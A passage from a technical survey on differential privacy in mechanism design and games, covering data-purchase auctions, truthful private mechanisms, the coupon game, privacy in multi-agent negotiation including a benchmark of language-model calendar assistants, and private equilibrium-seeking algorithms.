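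The analyst's problem is then an ordinary auction in which many sellers offer the same good. Suppose 1,000 people have values of v evenly spaced from $0.10 to $100, and the budget is $500. In Ghosh and Roth's auction, the analyst buys ε = 0.007 from the 854 people with the lowest values and pays each of them 59 cents. The analyst then counts half of the other 146 as having the condition and adds Laplace noise to the total. The estimate is within about 233 of the truth two times in three. Sellers who overstate v cannot raise their payment and can lose the sale.

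This auction protects the medical record but not v, which can be just as revealing. If Alice visits an oncologist and then asks far more for her privacy, her price is a clue to her diagnosis. Ghosh and Roth prove that if v is also private and has no upper limit, no mechanism can both compensate everybody and produce a useful estimate. Any useful estimate requires the participants' values of ε to add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If everyone's v is at least a million dollars, the analyst must therefore pay a total of at least about $288,000, and any smaller total has probability zero. Under ε-differential privacy, that smaller total must then have probability zero for every other set of reports too. Because v has no upper limit, the same argument rules out every finite payment.

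Capping v avoids the problem, but people whose v exceeds the cap will not take part, and they may differ from the rest in the trait the analyst is studying. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) extends the impossibility result to many other privacy costs, including some based on the weaker (ε, δ) condition and some that depend on the actual database instead of the worst-case one.

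### When honesty reveals more than it gains

In Ghosh and Roth's model, sellers cannot falsify their data. In *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, Xiao (2012) studies people who can falsify theirs, and asks whether they will be honest if a mechanism is both differentially private and truthful in the usual sense, which ignores privacy costs.

The first version of the paper, from 2011, measured the cost by mutual information. The later version allows any cost that meets two conditions. The cost must be zero if a person's report does not depend on their type, and for an honest person it must be at least roughly proportional to the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. The first condition means the cost depends on a person's whole strategy. Someone who always claims to smoke reveals nothing, even if they do smoke, whereas an honest smoker who gives the same answer reveals the truth.

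Xiao's example is a town that wants to build a hospital on a long road. Each resident wants it close to home. If the town builds at the median of the reported addresses, nobody can gain by lying. To protect residents' privacy, the town divides the road into sections, adds noise to the number of residents in each, and builds at the median location calculated from the noisy counts. This method is differentially private, and residents who don't care about privacy still do best by reporting their true addresses.

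If the town also publishes the noisy counts for other agencies to use, the mechanism is still differentially private and the hospital's location doesn't change. But if all the other residents live at one end of the road, one person's report almost never affects the median. The benefit of reporting honestly shrinks exponentially as the population grows, while the counts leak about as much as ε allows regardless of population. A resident who gives privacy even a modest weight does better by always reporting the same address, wherever they live. This arrangement of homes is extreme, but a mechanism is truthful only if honesty is best in every case.

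### ε as an upper limit on the cost

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, object to both measures. They argue that v·ε can greatly overstate what a person typically loses, because ε describes the worst output, which may be very unlikely. They object to mutual information because it depends on a strategy the observer may not know. Suppose Alice is making Bob a sandwich and asks whether he prefers rye or wholewheat, and he is equally likely to prefer either. If he answers honestly, the mutual information between his preference and his answer is one bit, and if he answers by tossing a coin, it is zero. But Alice hears each answer half the time in both cases, so she cannot tell which strategy he is using.

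This objection is weaker in an equilibrium, where Alice's beliefs match Bob's actual strategy. She would then treat an honest answer as proof of his preference and ignore a random one. Nissim and colleagues accept that the coin protects Bob even if Alice knows about it, but they argue that he gives up a good sandwich for protection he may not need.

They therefore assume only that the cost is at most v·ε. This covers agents who measure their loss by mutual information, since mutual information cannot exceed ε. In one example, a publisher asks readers which of two magazines they prefer and privately sends each reader the one they name. If the right magazine is worth at least $2 more to each reader than the wrong one, and nobody's v exceeds $40, readers do best by answering honestly at any ε below 0.05. A reader who lied would lose at least $2 by getting the wrong magazine and save less than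 $2 in privacy costs. At ε = 0.04, the probability that the exponential mechanism announces a magazine trailing by more than 300 votes is at most 0.25%.

Some people may have a v above $40. The publisher ignores their votes if they admit this, but they may not admit it. If there are 50 of them, the same guarantee holds only for a magazine that trails by more than 400 votes. These readers still get differential privacy, but the model does not predict what they will do. They matter less in a large population, because the publisher can lower ε, which raises the limit on v. If the average v is $2, at most 2% of readers can have a v above $100.

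Nissim and colleagues prove a general version by using the earlier device of occasionally forcing people to act on their reports. Suppose this happens with probability q, there are m options, and a false report costs at least g whenever a forced option exposes it. Honesty is then dominant for everyone with v up to v_max if

(v_max + 4) · ε ≤ q · g / m

With q = 0.04, g = 0.1 and two options, ε can be at most 0.0005 if nobody values privacy and about 0.00014 if v_max is 10.

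An upper limit on the privacy cost is enough for a designer who wants honest reports. It cannot show that people will lie when ε is larger, because their actual cost may be far below the limit. For the same reason, the designer cannot count on privacy costs to deter liars. Ghosh and Roth's auction does depend on this deterrence, so they assume that selling data costs a person exactly v·ε, rather than at most v·ε.

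### A cost for each outcome

In the magazine poll, a reader who tells the truth gets a private reward. Elections are harder, because the only reward for an honest vote is its effect on the public result, and that same effect reveals the vote. In *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, Chen, Chong and colleagues (2011) solve this by assuming that the privacy harm to a person depends on the outcome that actually occurs. If changing the person's report barely changes the probability of that outcome, the harm is small.

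Suppose the other voters give one candidate a lead of 200 votes. The election adds Laplace noise to the margin, with ε = 0.1, and announces only the winner. One more person's vote makes the lead 201 or 199, so the trailing candidate wins with probability 0.0000216 or 0.0000239. A win for the trailing candidate would change the odds on how that person voted by about 10%, while a win for the leader, which is almost certain, changes them by about two parts in a million.

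Let the loss from an outcome be v times the logarithm of this change in odds, with v = 20, and let victory for the preferred candidate be worth 10. There are two cases for any given draw of the noise.

- If the vote does not change the winner, the privacy cost is the same whichever way the person voted, since it depends only on the outcome and the other votes.
- If the vote does change the winner, honesty gains 10, and the privacy costs of the two outcomes differ by at most 2.

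Voting honestly is therefore never worse than lying, and is sometimes better. The upper limit v·ε is not enough to show this, because under that limit a lie could save up to 2 with certainty, while the expected benefit of an honest vote is only about 0.00002.

Chen, Chong and colleagues prove truthfulness for a two-candidate election, for a version of the hospital problem with a limited set of locations, and for a general choice among public projects with payments. In each case, welfare per person approaches the best possible as the population grows. Their model needs no prior, which they consider an advantage over mutual information. They also prove that any mechanism that is truthful in their model remains truthful when privacy loss is measured by mutual information. Like Xiao's hospital, though, the election depends on not publishing too much, and they note that leaving out the vote tally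 makes a significant difference to privacy.

### The coupon game with ε as the cost

These results show how a designer can make honesty worthwhile. The coupon game tests how well the models predict behavior, because nobody designs it to encourage honesty. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan begin with a version in which the insurer neither guesses nor charges anything. The driver loses v·ε, where the driver's own strategy determines ε.

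Suppose 60% of drivers have bad eyesight and 40% like speed, the matching coupon is worth 10 to either type, and v = 1. The driver chooses a strategy before learning their type. If both types ask for the coupon they want with probability p, the expected payoff is

10p − ln(p / (1 − p))

The payoff is greatest at p = 0.887, where it is 6.81 and ε = 2.06. Among strategies that reveal nothing, the best is to always ask for the eyewear coupon, which has a payoff of 6. The driver therefore plays randomized response. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan prove that this is the unique best strategy whenever the coupons are valuable enough to both types.

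If the coupon is worth 20, the truth probability rises to 0.947. It can never reach 1, because always telling the truth would make ε infinite, and the cost with it. When the coupon is worth less than about 6.9, the driver reveals nothing and ε is 0. Just above that value, ε jumps to about 1.5.

The prediction also depends on when the driver decides. If each type chooses separately after the driver learns their type, and the coupon is again worth 10, there are many equilibria. In some, both types are honest with the same probability, which can be anything from 0.9 to 0.99995, and in others both almost always ask for the same coupon. The prediction also changes if privacy loss is measured by mutual information instead of ε. With two equally likely types, a coupon worth 10 and v = 1, the best probability of telling the truth is then 0.99995, compared with 0.887 when the privacy loss is valued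 at v·ε. Determining which model describes real drivers would require evidence about them.

### Paying for what the insurer believes

To see which assumption is more reasonable, Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan replace the assumed harm from losing privacy with actual payments. The driver no longer cares about privacy for its own sake, but loses money if the insurer learns their type.

In one version, the insurer states a probability for each of the two types, and the driver pays more when the insurer gives the driver's true type a higher probability. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the insurer earns the most by stating its true belief. The rule is also symmetric, meaning it treats the two types alike. Under the standard quadratic rule, the driver pays 4y − 2y², where y is the probability the insurer gives to the driver's true type.

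Suppose the matching coupon is worth 1. In equilibrium, the insurer is 75% sure that a driver wants whichever coupon they ask for. An honest driver pays 1.875, while one who lies pays 0.875. The difference equals the value of the coupon, so both types are willing to randomise. For the insurer's beliefs to be correct, 1,000 drivers must behave as follows.

| | Ask for eyewear | Ask for the races | Probability of honesty |
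|---|---|---|---|
| 600 with bad eyesight | 525 | 75 | 0.875 |
| 400 who like speed | 175 | 225 | 0.5625 |

The two types of driver are honest with different probabilities, so their strategy is not randomized response, even though the insurer's beliefs are symmetric. The largest likelihood ratio is 0.5625/0.125, so ε is ln 4.5, or about 1.50. Unlike the driver who loses v·ε, these drivers become completely honest if the coupon is valuable enough (here, worth at least 2). The insurer also gains from offering the coupon, earning an average of 1.625 per driver, compared with 1.52 if it had to rely on its prior.

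### Paying only for a correct guess

The result is quite different in the original game, where the driver pays 1 only if the insurer guesses right. Suppose the matching coupon is worth 0.3 to drivers with bad eyesight and 0.5 to those who like speed. In equilibrium, everyone who likes speed asks for the race coupon, but drivers with bad eyesight ask for the eyewear coupon only one third of the time.

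Out of 1,000 drivers, 200 ask for eyewear, and all 200 have bad eyesight. The other 800 requests come equally from drivers with good and bad eyesight. Since an eyewear request proves that the driver has bad eyesight, ε is infinite. The mutual information between requests and eyesight is about 0.12 nats. But the insurer guesses right for 600 drivers, the same number as if it had ignored the requests and always guessed bad eyesight.

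Drivers of both types are better off than they would be without the coupon. Without it, the insurer would guess bad eyesight every time, so drivers with bad eyesight would lose 1 and those who like speed would lose nothing. With the coupon, the insurer guesses "likes speed" after 30% of the requests for the races. Drivers with bad eyesight then lose 0.7 on average, and those who like speed gain 0.2. A bound on harm based on ε still holds here, but it places no limit on the harm because ε is infinite.

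If both types value the coupon equally, at less than 1, there are infinitely many equilibria. In one of them, the drivers play randomized response and tell the truth with probability 0.6.

The same pattern can appear even if no driver randomizes. Suppose the coupon's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across drivers and does not depend on their type. Drivers who value it above 0.4 then ask for the coupon they want, and everyone else asks for the other. The insurer doesn't know how much a particular driver values the coupon, so their choices look to it like randomized response with a truth probability of 0.6, or ε = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan suggest that a threshold like this explains why people hide an illness from the public but tell their doctor, from whom they have much more to gain.

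### An insurer that can decline to guess

In the last version, the insurer may decline to guess, because a wrong guess can be expensive. Suppose it earns 1 for correctly guessing bad eyesight and 2.25 for correctly guessing a taste for speed, but pays the driver 3 for any wrong guess. With no information beyond the prior, it would not guess. The table shows the equilibrium for four values of the matching coupon, which is the same for both types.

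| Value of coupon | Honesty, bad eyesight | Honesty, likes speed | Insurer guesses after an eyewear request | Insurer guesses after a races request | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1 | ∞ |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ∞ |

At the two lower coupon values, the drivers play randomized response with ε = ln 2. Tripling the coupon's value does not make them more honest, but it makes the insurer guess more often. In such an equilibrium, each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between its options. The drivers' probabilities therefore depend on what the insurer earns and pays, while the insurer's depend on what the coupon is worth. When the coupon is worth more than about 3.4, the drivers' behaviour changes abruptly and ε becomes infinite.

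Randomized response arises only when the payments exactly balance the shares of the two types. If the reward for identifying a taste for speed were slightly different, the two types would be honest with different probabilities. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan conclude that none of their games fully reproduces the behaviour of an agent who loses v·ε. Once the coupon is worth more than hiding, such an agent gives up a little more privacy each time the coupon improves.

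### Noise that players choose for themselves

Players in the Keynesian beauty contest that Elzayn and Schutzman study do trade accuracy for privacy, although, as noted earlier, their noise does not provide differential privacy. They might be employees in a company poll who fear that someone will hold their opinions against them. If s is the true state of the world, a player who guesses θ when the average guess is a receives

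−(1 − α) · (θ − a)² − α · (θ − s)²

minus a cost that depends on how well an observer can infer the player's private clue.

Suppose there are very many players and α = 0.5. Everyone sees a public estimate of s, and each player also has a private clue. Both have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Without privacy costs, each player's equilibrium guess puts a weight of one third on the clue and two thirds on the public estimate, which gets more weight because the other players see it too. Each player's expected payoff is −0.33. An observer who knows the public estimate can work out the clue exactly from the guess.

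If each player adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, both expected squared distances rise by 1 and the payoff falls to −1.33. By a posterior-based measure, this noise protects the clue well, because seeing the guess only reduces the standard deviation of the observer's uncertainty about the clue from 1.41 to 1.28, and the mutual information is only about 0.10 nats.

But two clues that are 30 apart lead to guesses 10 apart, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise, so the observer can almost always tell them apart. Local differential privacy would require enough noise to hide even differences of this size, and these players have no reason to add that much. They give up the most accuracy when they care strongly about privacy, and little when their clues are poor.

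## Privacy among agents that exchange messages over many rounds

A player in the beauty contest reveals a private clue through a single guess, but agents that must plan together may send hundreds of messages that all depend on the same private facts. How much privacy they lose depends partly on who sees those messages. An eavesdropper on the network may record every message and notice when an agent stays silent. A server that coordinates the agents sees whatever they send to it. Another agent may see only the messages addressed to it, but knowing its own data and moves can help it interpret them.

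### Counting what other agents can rule out

Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues developed an early posterior-based measure for this setting while working on software assistants that schedule meetings. *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)* (2005) and, at greater length, *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (2006) describe a user's private information as one of several possible states. The user places a value on what each other agent believes about that state, and the privacy loss is the fall in this value during the negotiation. The value need not reward secrecy. For example, a vegetarian may want everyone in a group ordering lunch to know about their diet.

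Suppose three assistants, for Ann, Bob and Carol, must arrange a meeting at 9 am or 4 pm. Each user is free or busy at each time, so each is in one of four states. Bob's assistant starts with no idea which state Ann is in, and then receives a message that she is free at 4 pm, which leaves two possible states. The table shows the privacy loss from this message, measured in three of the ways that Maheswaran and colleagues suggest, as a share of the most that Ann could lose to Bob.

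| What Ann values | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of states still possible | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The logarithm of that number, to base 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The chance that a random guess at her state is wrong | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Whether privacy loss rises or falls can depend on the measure used. Maheswaran and colleagues tested SynchBB, an algorithm in which agents pass partial costs up and down a chain. When they increased the number of values a user could place on each time slot from three to seven, the loss rose from 0.7 to 0.9 by the first measure but fell from 0.65 to 0.55 by the third.

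They also questioned the common argument that letting agents negotiate directly protects privacy better than sending everything to one place. Each of three agents can lose one unit of privacy to each of the other two, so the group has six units to lose. If two agents send their full calendars to the third, the group loses two units, or 1/3. Under OptAPO, an algorithm that starts with agents sharing their constraints with their neighbours, one agent reveals its calendar to both of the others and they reveal theirs to it, so the group loses at least four units, or 2/3. This calculation treats all recipients alike, and users who particularly distrusted the central agent might still prefer OptAPO. Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms*, point out that privacy is a main reason for using distributed constraint optimization (DCOP)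 algorithms, the family that includes OptAPO, but that their privacy loss had not been rigorously measured.

Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, apply the framework to language models. Five assistants, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, arrange five meetings in turn by sending each other messages. For each slot, an observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is occupied, and the score adds up how far these probabilities move:

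loss = Σ |belief after the round − 0.5|

When existing appointments differed in how costly they were to move, average leakage scores ranged from 3.5 for Llama 4 Maverick to 15.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.4 Mini had the second-lowest score, 4.6, but also the highest avoidable costs and the most uneven share of the burden. It mentioned its own costs or constraints 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its partners had little basis for sharing the burden fairly. Llama 4 Maverick had both the lowest leakage and the fairest result, which suggests that agents can limit leakage without sacrificing fairness.

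The scores are rough. Zou and colleagues asked each model how its beliefs had changed and counted only changes towards the truth. A separate model that read the messages found more leakage, so they treat the scores as a lower limit. The scores also assume a starting probability of 0.5, which is a convention. Errands filled 60% to 100% of each calendar at the start, so an observer who knew this would learn less from hearing that a slot was taken.

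### Why noise needs a schedule

If an agent sends the same number in every round with fresh noise, an observer can average out the noise, and the values of ε add up as they do for repeated questions to a database. With a small δ, a more careful calculation gives a total that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, though still without an upper limit. Zhao and Chen (2026) note the square-root growth in *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning*, a study of devices that train a model together and choose their own ε.

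Agents searching for an equilibrium can keep their total privacy loss from growing without limit because they don't have to keep sending the same number. They adjust their actions in steps that shrink over time, so their private data affect later messages less. With Laplace noise, the privacy loss in each round is at most the largest change that private data can make to the messages, divided by the scale of the noise. The designer has to choose the step sizes and noise scale in each round so that these losses have a finite sum.

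Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Guarantee for Nash Equilibrium Computation of Aggregative Games*, describe a schedule from earlier work in which both shrink by a constant percentage per round. Suppose a player's step in round k is at most 0.1 · 0.9^k and the noise has scale 0.95^k. A different cost function could reverse the step, which would change the message by up to 0.2 · 0.9^k. The losses then add up to at most

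0.2 / (1 − 0.9/0.95) = 3.8

however long the search lasts. But the steps also have a finite total, 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. A player who starts more than one unit away from the equilibrium can never reach it. Steps that shrink more slowly can cover any distance, but the designer then needs another way to keep the noise from disturbing the result.

### A private search for an equilibrium

Meng and Ma (2026) propose such a method in *Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games*. In an aggregative game, each player's cost depends on their own action and the average action of all players. Their example has five electricity users, each with a preferred level of consumption between 50 and 70. The price rises with total consumption, so in equilibrium they use between 41.5 and 61.1. No user sees the total. Each user has a private cost function and keeps an estimate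 of average consumption, and updates this estimate in every round k as follows.

1. The player compares the current estimate with the last one they sent and decides at random whether to send a new one. The larger the difference, the more likely they are to send it.
2. A player who sends an estimate first rounds it at random to a multiple of 15. An estimate of 51 becomes 60 with probability 0.4 and 45 with probability 0.6, so the message is right on average.
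3. The player moves their consumption in the direction that lowers their cost, given their own estimate. The step size is λₖ.
4. The player moves their estimate towards the values that neighbours last sent, with a weight γₖ, and adds the change in their own consumption. The estimates therefore always average to the true average consumption.

The observer is an eavesdropper who sees all the messages and silences. Both random choices limit what this observer learns. If a player's estimate changes by 0.3, the probability of each rounded value changes by at most 0.3/15, or 0.02. The method satisfies the weaker form of differential privacy in round k with ε = 0 and

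δₖ = (A/√γₖ + 1/d) · C · λₖ²/γₖ

where d is the rounding interval, A depends on the rule for sending and C on the game. The values of δₖ add up over the rounds. With earlier methods based on random rounding, the total could reach 1, which is no protection at all. Meng and Ma keep it finite by making λₖ shrink roughly in proportion to k^−0.95 and γₖ to k^−0.55. The largest term of δₖ then shrinks as k^−1.075, just fast enough for a finite sum, since k^−1 would already be too slow. The total falls below 1 if the rounding interval is wide enough and the sending rule reacts weakly enough to changes.

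The steps λₖ sum to infinity, so players can reach the equilibrium from any starting point, and the shrinking weight γₖ suppresses the errors from rounding and skipped messages. Meng and Ma prove that the players converge to the exact equilibrium with probability 1. In their simulation, an older method with rapidly shrinking steps stopped improving after about 200 rounds, while theirs came much closer to the equilibrium. Each player sent a message in only 7% to 9% of rounds.

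This accuracy comes with a narrower guarantee, which treats two cost functions as neighbouring only if they lead to the same behaviour near the equilibrium. A user whose preferred consumption was 51 instead of 50 would settle at a different level, so the guarantee does not cover that difference. Some such restriction is hard to avoid, because an observer can work out where players settled by averaging enough of the rounded messages they send afterwards.

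A guarantee with ε = 0 and a positive δ also allows rare messages that reveal a lot. An estimate of 59.9 becomes 45 once in 150 times, but an estimate of 60.1 never does, so a message of 45 rules out 60.1.

It is also unclear how strong the guarantee was in the simulation. Meng and Ma report a δ of 0.046 at round 1,500. If that is for one round, as their notation suggests, the total over all rounds is far above 1, because δₖ was larger in every earlier round. If it is the total, the protection is good on average, since an observer who began by thinking two neighbouring cost functions equally likely could guess the right one at most 52.3% of the time.

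### Adding a prior and correlated players

Cheng and colleagues study the same kind of search with Laplace noise, but measure its privacy by pointwise maximal leakage, the logarithm of the largest ratio of posterior to prior. The secret is the full set of players' cost functions. For two possible sets f and f′, let L(f, f′) be the sum over all rounds of the largest difference in the players' estimates, divided by the scale of the noise. Differential privacy for the whole group takes the largest L. Cheng and colleagues instead average over the prior, and prove that the leakage is at most the largest value, over all f′, of

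−ln E[e^−L(f, f′)]

where f is drawn from the prior. This is never higher than the largest L. If there are two equally likely sets of cost functions with L = 3 between them, the leakage bound is 0.64.

The lower number does not mean that the players have more privacy, because the noise is the same and an observer's belief in one of the two sets could still rise from 0.50 to 0.95. This rise gives a leakage of only 0.64 because no output can more than double a probability of one half. Cheng and colleagues give both measures the same numerical budget in their simulations and find that designs based on leakage reach the equilibrium more accurately. At least part of this advantage comes from the lower noise that the leakage measure permits at the same budget.

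The comparison changes when the secret is one player's cost function and the players are correlated. Cheng and colleagues use a vaccination game in which each player's costs depend on whether they are infected, and the first player's infection makes a particular pattern among the others more likely. With N players, the formula for the largest posterior is the same as for a single record, except that Nε replaces ε. If the prior probability that the first player is in one of the two conditions is 0.1, and ε = 0.1, the limits are as follows.

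| Players | Highest possible posterior for the first player |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 100 | more than 0.999 |

These are upper limits, but Cheng and colleagues also prove that the leakage approaches its maximum as the number of players grows. More generally, however small ε is, they can construct correlated players and an algorithm whose leakage about one player is arbitrarily close to full disclosure.

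Cheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated attacker that adjusts its guesses about the players' costs until they reproduce the observed messages. With more than ten players, the attacker gained more information about the first player than ε would allow if the players were independent. They conclude that differential privacy fails to capture the leakage. But as with identical twins in a genetic database, ε still correctly limits what the first player's own cost function adds to the messages. If the prior is unknown, they suggest taking the worst case over all priors, which gives the same guarantee for the whole group as differential privacy.

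### When noise lowers an agent's costs

Noise in shared information usually makes coordination harder. *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* examines whether the noise must harm every agent. Each agent has a position and a target, and sends noisy versions of both to a cloud computer, which calculates equilibrium strategies and returns instructions. This computer is the observer. The agents rely on it for coordination but do not trust it with their data.

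The guarantee covers an agent's whole path, so it does not weaken from round to round. But it hides the difference between two paths only if the total distance between them is small enough. In the study's example, the limit is 0.4. Two paths that differ by 0.1 in every round reach this limit after 16 rounds, because the total distance grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

An agent's cost of privacy is its long-run average cost with the noise minus its cost without it. If agents add noise only to their targets, agent i's cost of privacy is

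tr((Qⁱ + FᵀRⁱF) Σ)

Here Σ describes the noise, F describes how strongly the noise affects the controls, Qⁱ contains the penalties for missing targets, and Rⁱ contains the penalties for using the controls. The symbol tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If no penalty is negative, meaning that no agent gains from missing targets or using the controls, the cost of privacy cannot be negative.

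Privacy noise can lower the cost of an agent that benefits from some distance between positions and targets. The study proves this for systems that settle down without intervention and respond only weakly to the controls, if the benefit outweighs the extra effort the noise causes. In a simulation with two agents, the first gained from being far from its own target, while the second wanted the first to be close to it. Noise with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 lowered the first agent's average cost from −4.47 to −6.45. When the study reversed the sign of the large penalties, so that each agent wanted to reach its own target, the noise raised the first agent's cost by about 2.

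Most of this gain arises because the model calculates costs from the distance to the noisy target, not the true one. The noise has a variance of 1 in each of two directions, and the first agent's penalty in each direction is −1, so the noise changes its cost by −2 even if nobody behaves differently. The controls in this example are so weak that behaviour hardly changes, unlike in the advertiser's market, where stronger privacy changed what people bought. An agent whose cost depended on its true target would gain almost nothing from the noise.

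### Learning from games that many people play

A server can also learn a good strategy from many users without finding out what happened in any one user's game. *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) gives the first differentially private method for doing this in extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence and may not see everything that others have done. The server sends each user a strategy. The user plays one game with it, sees a loss between 0 and 1, and sends back a noisy report.

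The report contains a number for every action the strategy might have called for. The number is the user's loss for the last action taken and 0 for all the others. The user then adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each number. If the opponents had played differently, at most two of the original numbers would have changed, each by at most 1. The report is therefore ε-locally differentially private, and the server cannot reliably infer which moves took place or how the game ended. The server uses the reports to make actions with lower estimated losses more likely in later strategies.

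Pasteris and colleagues measure performance by regret, the expected total loss minus the loss from always using the best single strategy. For T games, A possible actions, S possible strategies and ε below 1, the regret is at most

1 + 2√((6 ln T / ε + 9(e − 2)/ε²) · A · ln S · T)

Suppose a user first chooses whether to stop or continue, and after continuing faces one of nine situations with two actions each. This game has 20 actions and 513 strategies. At ε = 0.5, the average regret per game is at most 0.31 after a million games and 0.035 after 100 million. At ε = 0.1, it is at most 0.094 after 100 million. The bound holds for any sequence of opponents that does not adapt to the server's choices.

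Running more games does not weaken any user's protection as long as each game has a different user, but a user who played many games would lose more privacy with each one.
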